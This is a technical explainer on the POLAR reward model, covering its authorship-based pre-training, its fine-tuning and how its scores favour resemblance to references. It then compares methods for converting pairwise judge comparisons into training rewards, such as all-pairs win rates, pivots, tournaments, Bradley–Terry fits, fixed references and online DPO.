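The formula is also slightly idealised because the theorem assumes that the two candidates are independent once the reference is fixed. POLAR's candidates aren't quite independent because they must come from different policies. With only two policies in the pool, the loss is lowest when a scores 1.18 points above b, not 1.51. The discrepancy should be small in a pool of well over a hundred models, like POLAR's, because excluding one policy hardly changes what the rest produce on average.

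### How the learned score differs from the derived reward

The reward in the derivation compares the target policy with the initial policy. POLAR's pre-training score instead compares the policy that likely produced the reference with the other policies in the pre-training pool, which may not include the initial policy.

The judge also has to infer the target from a single response. If policy 1 were given as the target, the log ratio for answer a would be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With a as the reference, the score is only 0.75. Policy 1 supplies b as the reference one time in five, and then a scores −0.75. The average score for a is still positive, at 0.45, but the signal is weaker and noisier. Real references should give a better signal than this toy example because a long response contains many more clues about which policy wrote it than a one-letter answer does. Dou and colleagues suggest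 that using several references per prompt could reduce the variance, especially for open-ended tasks, though each one requires more computation.

The score also lacks the factor β. Suppose the initial policy gives a and b equally often, the reference is a, and β is 0.1. The raw scores would multiply the odds of a by more than three million, so the best policy would almost never answer b. Multiplying the scores by β first would make the best policy answer a 82% of the time, close to policy 1's 80%. The score indicates the direction in which the policy should change, but the size of the change depends on how the developers scale the score and the penalty.

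The average score measures how similar the training policy is to the target, although Dou and colleagues call it a distance. The loss gives higher scores to closer pairs, and the paper explains that a smaller difference earns a larger reward. The word "distance" comes from a step in their derivation, where the reward, averaged over the target's own responses and ignoring the constant, equals β times the KL divergence of the target from the initial policy.

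The score also isn't highest when the two policies match. Against references from policy 1, an exact copy of policy 1 would average 0.27, while a policy that always answered "a" would average 0.45. A policy that maximises this score will give the target's most characteristic answer every time and lose the target's variety, which may be desirable for arithmetic but probably isn't for poems.

### Authorship is not quality

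A more serious problem would remain even with a perfect discriminator, because policies differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a classifier that could tell which of five chatbots had written a response with 97.1% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Randomly shuffling the words of each response barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the evidence lay in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another language model had rephrased or translated the responses, so some of the evidence was in the content. For instance, ChatGPT tended towards detailed explanations while Claude was more concise, and neither habit is better for every question.

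A classifier can also tell apart models of equal ability. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on the same data and found that their benchmark scores were nearly identical. When the models differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and the order of the training data, a classifier still identified which of three had written a text 46.1% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A judge can lower POLAR's pre-training loss by learning such fingerprints, although they don't indicate quality.

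A single policy's responses also vary in quality. If the policy that wrote the reference often makes a particular mistake, the ideal same-author score will be higher for candidates that make it too.

### The target has to be good already

The derivation works equally well for a bad target. Swapping the initial and target columns in the three-response example reverses the signs of the rewards, so training would lead back to the first response. Dou and colleagues see this neutrality as an advantage. They argue that a criterion for ranking responses often has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so pre-training should not commit to either. The choice of reference then determines which responses count as good.

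*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of policies matters. Instead of using a classifier, it computed the reward as the log ratio of a response's probabilities under two language models, with the better-aligned model in the numerator. Across 221 pairs of models from the Mistral and Llama families, the reward tended to be more accurate on RewardBench when the gap between the two models on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability, was larger. When the gap was close to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Two models of similar quality still write differently, so the ratio still reflected differences between them, but it no longer tracked human preferences.

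Xu and colleagues had several models from successive rounds of DPO, each round starting from the model before it. Dividing by the original base model gave consistently better rewards than dividing by the model from the previous round, even though the derivation suggests using the actual starting point. A useful ratio apparently does not need the exact initial policy in the denominator, so POLAR's use of a general pool may do little harm. But this evidence concerns accuracy on labelled pairs, and it comes from models whose probabilities the researchers could calculate exactly.

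Dou and colleagues trained policies with POLAR using references generated by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The policies had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the information about quality therefore came from stronger models that had already been trained extensively on human preferences.

### What human fine-tuning has to supply

Even a good reference doesn't show which of its features the policy should reproduce. If it gives the right answer in a cheerful tone with three bullet points, a same-author score may depend on all of these features. The judge has to learn from human judgements that the answer matters most, that the tone matters for some requests, and that the bullet points usually don't matter. It also has to learn from them to separate good from bad responses by the same policy, which pre-training doesn't directly train it to do.

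POLAR's fine-tuning loss has the same form as its pre-training loss, but human rankings, rather than which policy wrote each response, determine which response should score higher. The best of three responses becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second best above the worst.

To measure how much this adds, Dou and colleagues gave the judge the best response to each prompt as a reference and asked it to choose the better of the second and third best. The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR was right 66.3% of the time after pre-training alone and 74.0% after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 50%, so similarity to the best response is evidently some guide to quality. But an OpenAI embedding model that only measured how similar each candidate's text was to the reference reached 65.5%. By this measure, same-author pre-training alone did barely better than an off-the-shelf similarity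 score. In creative writing, where many good answers look nothing like the reference, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 64.5% to 85.5%.

The fine-tuned judge still gives a lot of weight to resemblance. Dou and colleagues asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", with a one-sentence reference that gave the correct answer, three. These are some of the scores from the 7-billion-parameter POLAR:

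| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.690 |
| Correct answer in a differently worded sentence | −1.341 |
| Correct answer after spelling out the word and counting | −6.476 |
| Wrong answer in the reference's wording | −9.523 |

Every correct answer scored higher than the wrong one. But the candidate that showed its counting scored about 7 points below the copy, while the one with the wrong number scored about 10 below. On a request for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, a good summary unlike the reference scored −6.918. A near-copy of the reference that added wizards to the plot scored −7.711, less than a point lower.

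## How POLAR is pre-trained, fine-tuned and used to score

POLAR starts from InternLM2.5, an ordinary language model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Dou and colleagues took versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, the larger already trained to predict the next token on 4 trillion tokens of text. They then trained both to tell policies apart, a stage they call pre-training, although it is the second round for the underlying network. After a short fine-tuning stage, they used the finished reward model to supply rewards for training other models. The table shows the stages for the 7-billion-parameter version.

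| Stage | Data | What decides which response should score higher | Nvidia H800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.6 trillion tokens written by language models | Which model wrote it | 912 for 175 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 150,000 prompts, each with three ranked responses | Human ranking | 16 for half an hour |
| Training a policy with PPO | 1.25 million prompts, each with one reference | POLAR's score | 32 for 48 hours |

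Pre-training the larger judge took about 160,000 chip-hours and fine-tuning it took 8, so almost all of the compute went into learning to recognise authorship. Pre-training the smaller judge on 0.94 trillion tokens took about 18,000 chip-hours (320 chips for 57 hours).

### Where the pre-training text comes from

Each pre-training example starts with a text prefix of random length, from 1 to 1,024 tokens, taken from a corpus of the kind used to train language models. Two policies drawn from a pool then continue the prefix. The first writes two continuations, which serve as the reference and the matching candidate, and the second writes one, which serves as the other candidate. Each continuation can be up to 4,096 tokens long, and even if all of them were that long, 3.6 trillion tokens would make nearly 300 million examples.

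Base models, which only continue text, wrote 3.56 trillion tokens of POLAR's pre-training text. Chat models answering instructions wrote the remaining 0.04 trillion, about 1%. Plain continuations are easy to produce in large quantities because any passage can serve as a prompt. But POLAR is meant to compare answers to users' requests, and only a small share of its training before fine-tuning involves such answers.

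The pool has 131 base models and 53 chat models. Of the base models, 53 are published models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Qwen, Llama, Yi and Gemma. The other 78 are checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of a single model, InternLM3-8B. If the software drew every base model equally often, both policies would be snapshots of InternLM3-8B in 35% of the examples. Neighbouring snapshots must be very hard to tell apart, but an early snapshot has learned less than a late one, so these examples probably train the judge to detect some differences in skill as well as style.

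Three of the four policies that Dou and colleagues later trained with POLAR were in the pool: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, comes from the same family as the 78 snapshots. POLAR's training data therefore included text from each of these policies or a closely related model, at least as they were before reinforcement learning. The four models that wrote the references were not in the pool, but the fine-tuning data included responses from them. Those experiments don't test how well POLAR works with models that are entirely new to it.

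How the policies are sampled also affects what the judge can learn. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens. Dou and colleagues found that a low temperature left too little contrast between responses, while a high one distorted the policies' characteristic behaviour. They chose a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but excluded the least likely tokens. Some policies got stuck repeating themselves. The developers shortened the repetitions but kept some trace of them, because looping is part of how those policies behave. Looping also clearly indicates poor quality, which few other clues to a response's authorship do.

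Writing trillions of tokens with language models takes a lot of computation, and the chip-hours in the table cover only the judge's training. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic per parameter as training on one, and the base models in the pool average about 12 billion parameters. If the software used them equally often, writing the text took roughly a little over half as much arithmetic as training the 7-billion-parameter judge on it. Generation usually uses chips less efficiently, so the chip-hours may have been closer to those for training. Dou and colleagues expect the computation needed to generate text to make larger versions harder to train, though one set of texts can train any number of judges.

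### Input and loss

POLAR takes the prompt, the reference and the candidate as one sequence, with special tokens marking the parts. The added linear layer computes the score at one of these tokens, the reward token. The network processes the sequence from left to right, so the reward token must come after all the text that the score should reflect.

Both training stages use the loss given earlier, −log σ(r(y⁺, t) − r(y⁻, t)), and differ only in how they fill the three places.

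| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference t | First response from policy 1 | Response that people ranked best |
| Candidate y⁺ | Second response from policy 1 | Response ranked second |
| Candidate y⁻ | Response from policy 2 | Response ranked last |

The reference and the matching candidate are interchangeable in pre-training, because the same policy wrote both, but not in fine-tuning, where the reference is always the better of the two. The finished score is therefore not a symmetric measure of similarity, and swapping the reference and the candidate may change it.

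To choose the training settings for the large judges, Dou and colleagues trained many small ones, with up to 924 million parameters, and fitted formulas to the results. The best batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of pre-training data and hardly depended on the size of the judge. The best learning rate was lower when the original language model had already been trained on more text. They chose a batch size of 4,343 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

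### What a larger judge gains

Dou and colleagues also measured how the pre-training loss falls as the judge grows. They trained five judges, with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens, and tested them on examples kept out of training. Two formulas fit the results closely:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad\qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

N is the number of parameters, and C is the amount of compute, divided optimally between a larger judge and more data. Increasing N tenfold lowers the loss by 9.3%, and increasing C tenfold lowers it by 7.6%.

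The loss is easier to interpret as a probability. A judge that gave the right candidate a probability of p every time would have a loss of −ln p, so the last column below gives p = e^(−loss).

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Equivalent probability for the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| (Guessing) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 50 million | 0.424 | 0.65 |
| 1 billion | 0.373 | 0.69 |
| 7 billion, extrapolated | 0.343 | 0.71 |

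At this rate, halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters. No judge could bring the loss to zero, because two similar policies will sometimes write responses that either could have written. The lowest achievable loss may be well above zero, since the pool contains so many snapshots of one model. The formulas have no term for this limit, so they must fail at some point. A 9% reduction could also be a larger share of the achievable reduction than it seems.

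The extrapolation is also long. The 7-billion-parameter judge is seven times as large as the largest judge in the experiment and trained on 67 times as much text. A close fit to five model sizes doesn't guarantee that the trend continues that far.

The loss also measures only how well POLAR tells policies apart, not how well it predicts human preferences. Dou and colleagues conclude that more compute consistently yields better reward models, but they did not fit such a formula to preference accuracy or to the quality of policies trained with the judge. Their two finished judges predicted human preferences about equally well, although training with the larger one produced better policies. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend in either measure.

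### Fine-tuning on ranked responses

Most of the 150,000 fine-tuning prompts come from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and a smaller number come from users of online chat platforms. The public datasets already contained two responses per prompt, so Dou and colleagues added a third from a model picked at random from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Company staff with relevant expertise then ranked the three.

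The main text of the paper describes this differently. It says a single policy writes all three responses, so the ranking has to capture differences in quality unrelated to authorship. The appendix makes clear that the responses to most prompts came from several models. The added response probably often ranked first and so became the reference, since the strong models are newer than the datasets. In those cases the judge learned to use a strong model's answer to choose between two older ones. This is close to how it is used later, when the same four models write the references, but it trains the judge less in separating good and bad responses from one policy.

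One pass through the data takes only about 470 updates at 320 examples per batch. The developers tried several settings and picked one that avoided overoptimisation.

Dou and colleagues present POLAR's small number of labels as a major advantage. They list about 150,000 labelled samples for POLAR, 15.1 million for WorldPM-72B (a reward model from the Qwen group) and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. However, both their own appendix and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) give 80,000 preference pairs for the Skywork model. The larger number probably belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2, a later series with a dataset of about 40 million pairs.

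By the corrected figure, POLAR used almost twice as many labelled prompts as Skywork-Reward-8B, and each prompt required ranking three responses instead of choosing between two. POLAR used fewer labelled examples than WorldPM, but it is less clear that they cost less to collect, because nearly all of WorldPM's pairs came from public forums. The saving is clearer in comparison with the InternLM2 reward models, which used more than 2.4 million pairs, though AI systems generated some of those.

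Developers who want a judge for their own purposes can skip the expensive pre-training stage. InternLM's *POLAR* code repository offers both sizes of the judge, before and after fine-tuning, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model card for *POLAR-7B-Base*, the larger judge before fine-tuning, recommends it for customised criteria. A law firm, for instance, could fine-tune it on prompts that each come with a reference answer, a better attempt and a worse attempt. The computing would cost little, so most of the expense would be the lawyers' time.

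### Supplying rewards to a policy

The 1.25 million prompts for PPO come from the same kinds of sources as the fine-tuning prompts, but the two sets don't overlap. One of the four strong models, again picked at random, wrote a single reference for each prompt. During training, POLAR scores the policy's response against that reference. Training used each prompt once, in about 1,200 batches of 1,024. Training a policy with 32 billion parameters took 72 hours on 64 chips.

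Because the references come from four models, one prompt may push the policy towards GPT-4o's way of answering and the next towards DeepSeek-R1's. Over the whole run, the policy moves towards a mixture of the four. This should partly cancel out habits that only one of the models has, but not those they share.

Because no people took part in building this dataset, it is cheap, but mistakes in the references go into training unless software catches them.

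The laboratory has since used POLAR in a much larger project, a scientific model for text and images described in *Intern-S1* (2025). The model learned more than 1,000 tasks at once through reinforcement learning. Rules and a separate verification model checked responses to questions with definite answers, while POLAR-7B was the main source of rewards for open-ended conversation. The references again came from randomly chosen strong models, some of them proprietary. Intern-S1 reasons in writing before it answers, and POLAR scored only the text after this reasoning.

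### What the published scores reward

The strawberry question shows why the text given to the judge matters. The paper's test used a one-sentence reference, and the repository has a second test whose reference also spells out the word and counts.

| Candidate | Score with the one-sentence reference | Score with the counting reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| One sentence, right answer | 0.69 (the same copy) | −6.71 |
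| Right count, right answer | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Wrong count, right answer | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Right count, wrong answer | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Wrong count, wrong answer | −10.94 | −8.47 |
| One sentence, wrong answer | −9.52 | −10.82 |

In both tests, POLAR scored every candidate without an error above every candidate with one, so it does respond to correctness. One candidate counted two r's and then concluded that there were three. A checker that looked only at the final answer would have accepted it, but POLAR scored it below every sound answer.

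But the ranking of the two correct answers depends on the reference. The short answer scores about 7 points higher than the one that counts when the reference is a single sentence, and almost 5 points lower when the reference counts. The counting candidates use numerals in the first test and number words in the second, which may explain a small part of this change. A user might reasonably prefer either answer, but the ranking shouldn't depend on how another model phrased its reply.

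Phrasing can also nearly cancel out the effect of correctness on the score. With the counting reference, the short correct answer scores only 0.4 points above the candidate that miscounts and contradicts itself. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the correct answer a 60% probability of being preferred. With the one-sentence reference, the gap between the same two kinds of answer is 10 points.

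Lightly rewording the one-sentence reference lowers the score by only 2 points, while the same reworded sentence with the wrong number scores −9.93. For short answers, then, an error lowers the score far more than a change of wording. When a candidate shows its working, the added working lowers the score more than the errors do. Correct working scores 7.2 points below the copy, and getting both the count and the answer wrong lowers the score by another 4.5.

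Dou and colleagues take the lower scores for faulty counting as a sign that POLAR can judge whether reasoning is valid. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that POLAR only looks for disagreements with the reference. The self-contradictory candidates each contain one number that disagrees with the reference, and their scores are nearly equal, even though one reaches the right answer and the other doesn't. The candidate with two such numbers scores lower still. A test with a wrong reference could help separate the two explanations, but the references in the published examples are all correct.

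The repository's simplest example is a question about the capital of China, with "Beijing." as the reference. The answer "Beijing." scores −0.57 and "Shanghai." scores −11.03. An exact copy of the reference can thus score above or below zero, which fits the reward's arbitrary zero point.

The request for one short, witty sentence about the first *Dune* novel is a harder test because it has no single right answer. Dou and colleagues tried a copy of the reference and five other summaries.

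| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Short, witty and accurate, but unlike the reference | −6.92 |
| Near-copy of the reference, with magic and dark wizards added | −7.71 |
| Witty but too long | −8.43 |
| Short and accurate but not witty | −8.65 |
| Short and witty, but covers several of the books | −10.36 |

The judge ranked the only faultless summary first, so it was not measuring only overlap with the reference's words. The rest of the ranking is harder to defend, because the near-copy invents a plot element and still beat an accurate summary whose only fault was a lack of wit. The near-copy also scored more than 2.6 points above the summary that covered too many books. Copying most of the reference's sentence seems to have offset much of the factual error.

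The developers chose these examples to illustrate how the judge works, so we can't tell from them how often it makes such trade-offs. But the examples do suggest what a policy would learn from the judge. If the policy's responses are all about equally unlike the reference, the differences between their scores will mostly reflect quality. But a response that happens to match the reference's style can gain several points without being any better. Developers are therefore partly training for the references' style, whether they intend to or not. Short references will tend to make the policy terse and discourage it from showing its working. Scoring only the final answer, as *Intern-S1* does, lets the policy reason at length without being penalised for differing from a short reference.

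### References from other prompts

Dou and colleagues list the cost of references as a limitation. They have begun to explore whether a reference written for one prompt can be used for another that requires similar reasoning. For example, a worked count of the n's in "banana" might work for the strawberry question. In their preliminary trials, POLAR could still give higher scores to correct responses when the reference came from a different prompt. They have not published figures and plan a systematic evaluation.

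A reference for the same prompt usually contains the right answer, so the judge can check whether the candidate agrees with it. A reference borrowed from another prompt can show only the method and style, so the judge would have to derive the answer from what the network has learned. A network of 7 billion parameters may manage that for counting letters but not for an obscure point of history. The task would also be unfamiliar, because the reference and candidate were always responses to the same prompt in training.

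If the early finding holds up, it would also be evidence against the simpler explanation of the strawberry scores, that the judge only looks for disagreements with the reference. A reference that counts two n's in "banana" contains no 3 to match, so looking for disagreements would not be enough to make a judge prefer the correct count for "strawberry".

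## How comparisons are turned into rewards for training

PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward for every response, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two. Developers therefore have to decide which responses to compare and how to turn the results into rewards. These decisions can change what the policy learns even if the judge stays the same.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt. The judge prefers y₁ to the other three. Among those three, it prefers y₂ to y₃, y₃ to y₄, and y₄ to y₂. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. A pairwise judge can produce a cycle because it decides each pair separately, whereas a scalar reward model's scores always put the responses in a single order.

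The table gives the number of comparisons each method needs for one prompt. Judging every pair in both orders, to correct for position bias, doubles these numbers.

| Method | Which responses meet | Comparisons for n responses | For n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Pivot | Each response and one picked at random | n − 1 | 7 |
| M knockout tournaments | Winners meet winners | M(n − 1) | 7 per tournament |
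| Live matching | Each new response and up to three earlier ones | 3n − 6 | 18 |
| k fixed references | Each response and each reference | kn | 8 per reference |
| Online DPO | The two responses in a training pair | 1 per pair | 1 per pair |

### Comparing every pair

The most thorough method compares all the responses with each other and uses the share of comparisons that a response wins:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

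The term in the sum is 1 if the judge prefers y_i to y_j and 0 otherwise. In the example, y₁ gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 1/3 each. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.29. The resulting values, called advantages, are 1.73 for y₁ and −0.58 for the others. Training makes y₁ more likely and the other three less likely by the same amount as each other.

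Equal rewards are a reasonable way to treat a cycle, since the judge's comparisons don't consistently rank any of the three responses above the others. *RRC* breaks cycles instead. Its judge votes several times on each pair, and the software accepts the clearest results first. Suppose y₂ beats y₃ by 7 votes to 1, y₃ beats y₄ by 6 to 2, and y₄ beats y₂ by 5 to 3. The two clearer results place y₂ above y₄, so the software reverses the 5–3 result. The four responses then have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins.

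This repair improved scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat ability, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. But it can exaggerate small differences. In the example, it gives y₂, y₃ and y₄ win rates of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whereas averaging the vote shares would give them 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 if y₁ won all its votes.

### Why not use the verdict's probability?

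An option that needs much less compute is to compare each response with a single opponent and use the judge's probability that the response wins as the reward. *RRC* found that this fails to use much of a generative judge's ability. The researchers trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same 40,500 labelled pairs. The generative judge was clearly more accurate at picking the better response on two benchmarks, but policies trained on its verdict probabilities were only slightly better than those trained with the scalar model.

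With 3-billion-parameter judges, the policy scored 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training on the generative judge's probabilities. When the same generative judge compared all pairs and the reward was the number of wins, the policy scored 36.4%.

One reason is that, as described earlier, written reasoning pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Another is that a probability measures how confident the judge is, not how much better the response is. A judge can be 99% sure that one response is slightly better than another. The number of wins is a more graded measure, because a much better response should beat more of its rivals.

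Counting wins also takes more computation. With the same number of judge calls and a majority vote, the probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval, so the extra calls account for 1.4 points of the 5-point gain. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, this matched version scored 45.2%, almost the same as the 45.6% from counting wins. The rest of the gain on AlpacaEval may come partly from comparing each response with several opponents, since the probability method normally uses only one.

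### Comparing with one pivot

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of comparisons by picking one response at random as the pivot. The judge compares each of the other responses with the pivot, in both orders. The pivot's own reward is its average score over all these comparisons.

If y₂ is the pivot in the example, y₁ and y₄ both beat it and get a reward of 1, y₃ loses to it and gets 0, and y₂ itself gets 1/3. So y₄ ties with y₁, although the judge prefers y₁ to y₄ and y₄ would lose two of its three comparisons if all pairs were compared. If y₁ were the pivot instead, the advantages would be the same as with all pairs, with half the comparisons. The same response can therefore get a high or a low reward depending on which response is the pivot.

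Exact ties are less likely in Aggarwal and colleagues' own system because the judge gives both responses a score from 0 to 10, but a response's score can still depend on the pivot. They tested several methods on open-ended chat prompts, using the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and judge. The table shows the number of calls for eight responses. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score corrects for the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

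| How the judge scored the responses | Judge calls | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | ArenaHard 2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No reinforcement learning) | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 |
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 |
| Against a pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 |

Comparing all pairs of responses beat scoring them one at a time on every measure, but comparing them with a single pivot brought little benefit. The pivot method gained 0.9 points on the length-controlled score but lost 3.4 on the uncorrected one, and the policy did no better on hard prompts than before training. Much of the benefit of comparison seems to come from comparing each response with several others.

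### Tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses knockout tournaments to train a model that searches the web and writes long research reports. The software pairs the responses at random. The judge picks the better response in each pair, using a list of criteria written for the query. Each winner earns a point and advances to the next round.

Suppose a tournament in the example starts with y₁ against y₂ and y₃ against y₄. The winners are y₁ and y₃, and y₁ wins the final. The points are 2 for y₁, 1 for y₃ and 0 for the others. These are the advantages under the three methods:

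| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Pivot y₂ | 0.96 | −0.58 | −1.35 | 0.96 |
| One tournament | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.90 |

Training makes y₃ more likely because of a lucky draw, even though y₃ would lose two of its three possible comparisons. The response y₂ gets no reward because it was compared with the best response in the first round.

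Repeating the tournament with new draws evens out the effect of the draw. After one tournament with each of the three possible draws, y₁ has six points and the others have one each, which gives the same advantages as comparing all pairs. But these three tournaments take nine comparisons, while comparing all pairs of the four responses takes only six. Repeated tournaments save comparisons only if the number of tournaments is less than half the number of responses.

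Yang and colleagues rescale the points so that the best response in each group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. GRPO standardises the rewards anyway, so the rescaling matters only because they add another point for following the required format. The scale matters for the same reason in *RRC*, which multiplies the number of wins by 0.1. Its results got worse when the multiplier rose above 1, perhaps because the scaled win counts outweighed the reward for correct formatting. *RRC* suggests that large multipliers amplify noise, but this is less likely because standardisation cancels any factor common to all the rewards.

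The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter policy, a 72-billion-parameter judge and eight responses per query. After one pass through the training data, three tournaments per query gave these results on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports:

| Reward | Judge calls per query | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored one at a time (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
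| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |

The tournaments scored 6 points higher than comparing all pairs, with a quarter fewer judge calls. The reason is unclear, since comparing all pairs gives the software more information from the same judge. After a second pass through the data, comparing all pairs scored higher, at 50.57 against 47.81 for three tournaments. A method that scored responses one at a time had reached 50.71 by then.

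Other tournament settings did better in the second pass. The best, at 55.09, put the responses in groups of four, let two advance from each, and repeated this eight times. That takes 24 calls, though the judge has to read four long reports in each one. Of the ten settings, seven beat comparing all pairs after the first pass and six did after the second. But running more tournaments did not reliably improve the results. After the first pass, the score was 42.4 with one knockout tournament, 51.0 with two, 52.3 with three, 46.3 with four and 47.0 with eight. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, so some of these differences are probably chance. They also used the same judge model for training and for the final evaluation, which may favour policies that fit that model's biases. The results are stronger evidence that tournaments are a workable way to reduce the amount of judging than that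 they train better policies.

### Estimating strength from incomplete comparisons

Win rates can mislead when responses have been compared with different opponents. Suppose the judge has made only three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat D. B and C each won one of two comparisons, so their win rates are equal. But B beat C directly and lost only to A, which no response beat.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, correct for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results for each prompt. The model gives each response a strength, β, and the software looks for the strengths that best explain who won. Its loss is

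$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\,o_{ij}\log\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) + (1 - o_{ij})\log\sigma(\beta_j - \beta_i)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2$$

where o_ij is the result of a comparison: above one half if response i won, below if it lost, and exactly one half for a tie. The first sum counts every comparison twice, once from each side. The last term keeps the strengths from becoming too large. Without it, if every win counted as 1, the best strength for an unbeaten response would be infinite.

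If each win counts as 1, the strengths in the example are about 0.72 for A, 0.14 for B, −0.14 for C and −0.72 for D. After rescaling, the rewards are 1, 0.60, 0.40 and 0, so B now ranks above C. The fit adds less when the judge has compared every pair, because it then ranks the responses in the same order as their win rates.

The fit allows a schedule that takes less compute, which Zhou and colleagues call a live tournament. When a response is finished, the judge compares it with the best, median and worst of the responses that finished earlier. Judging can therefore start while the policy is still generating the rest. With eight responses, this takes at most 18 comparisons.

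The method was used on problems with checkable answers, where a program usually provides the reward. But when all eight responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives GRPO no training signal. A judge then compares the reasoning in the responses. When all are wrong, for example, it tends to prefer a structured attempt to an unsupported guess. In the live version, 43% of groups needed the judge, so it made fewer than eight comparisons per group on average.

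The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, where several of the researchers work. These are its average scores on six tests of maths, science and coding:

| Source of rewards | Average score |
|---|---|
| Program only | 46.3 |
| Program, with separate scores for undecided groups | 51.3 |
| Program, with all pairs for undecided groups | 53.5 |
| Program, with live matching for undecided groups | 53.9 |
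| All pairs for every group, without the program | 51.6 |

Most of the improvement came from simply using a judge on groups that would otherwise have been wasted. Comparing responses added another 2 to 3 points. Live matching and all pairs did about equally well, each leading on some of the tests, so skipping a third of the comparisons apparently did no harm. Comparing all pairs in every group without the program also beat the program alone, but scored about 2 points lower than using the same comparisons only for groups the program left undecided. A reliable check therefore seems worth keeping where it can tell the responses apart.

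### Comparing with fixed references

A pivot comes from the group itself and changes with every prompt and training step. Alternatively, the software can prepare one or more references in advance and reward each response for the share of them that it beats:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_j]$$

Here a_1 to a_k are the references. With a single reference, the reward is either a win or a loss, while eight references allow nine values. POLAR, which helped to train the released model Intern-S1, also compares responses with a fixed reference, but its score is already a number, so there is no need to count wins.

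*RRC* generates its references, which it calls anchors, with a frozen model. It argues that references from the current policy would get stronger as training progresses, so the same response would receive lower rewards. GRPO should already remove much of this drift, because stronger references tend to lower the rewards of the whole group. References that are too weak may be a more serious problem, because if the policy improves until every response beats every reference, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

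With an 8-billion-parameter judge, policies trained against eight references scored 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.7% for all pairs and 35.8% for verdict probabilities. Taking the majority of eight votes on each comparison raised the first two scores to 41.3% and 40.0%. Adding references also helped, but at 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly, possibly because many references were alike.

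The main experiment in *RRC* needs more comparisons with references than without them, although the paper presents references as a way to reduce the number. Comparing eight responses with eight references takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of responses takes 28. With eight responses, references save comparisons only if there are three or fewer references. Training was still faster with references (10.6 hours against 13.2), perhaps because the software can judge each response without waiting for the whole group.

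### Training on the choice itself

Online DPO avoids the conversion because its loss uses the judge's choice directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

For both the winner w and the loser l, h is the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the frozen reference model. The coefficient β has the same role as in the KL penalty.

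This approach resembles using win rates, especially early in training. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so h is zero for every response. Each comparison then pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. Training on all six pairs in the example would push y₁ up three times, and each of the others up once and down twice. The net effect is +3 for y₁ and −1 for the rest, the same ratio as GRPO's advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The methods differ later because DPO pushes less on a pair once the policy strongly favours the winner.

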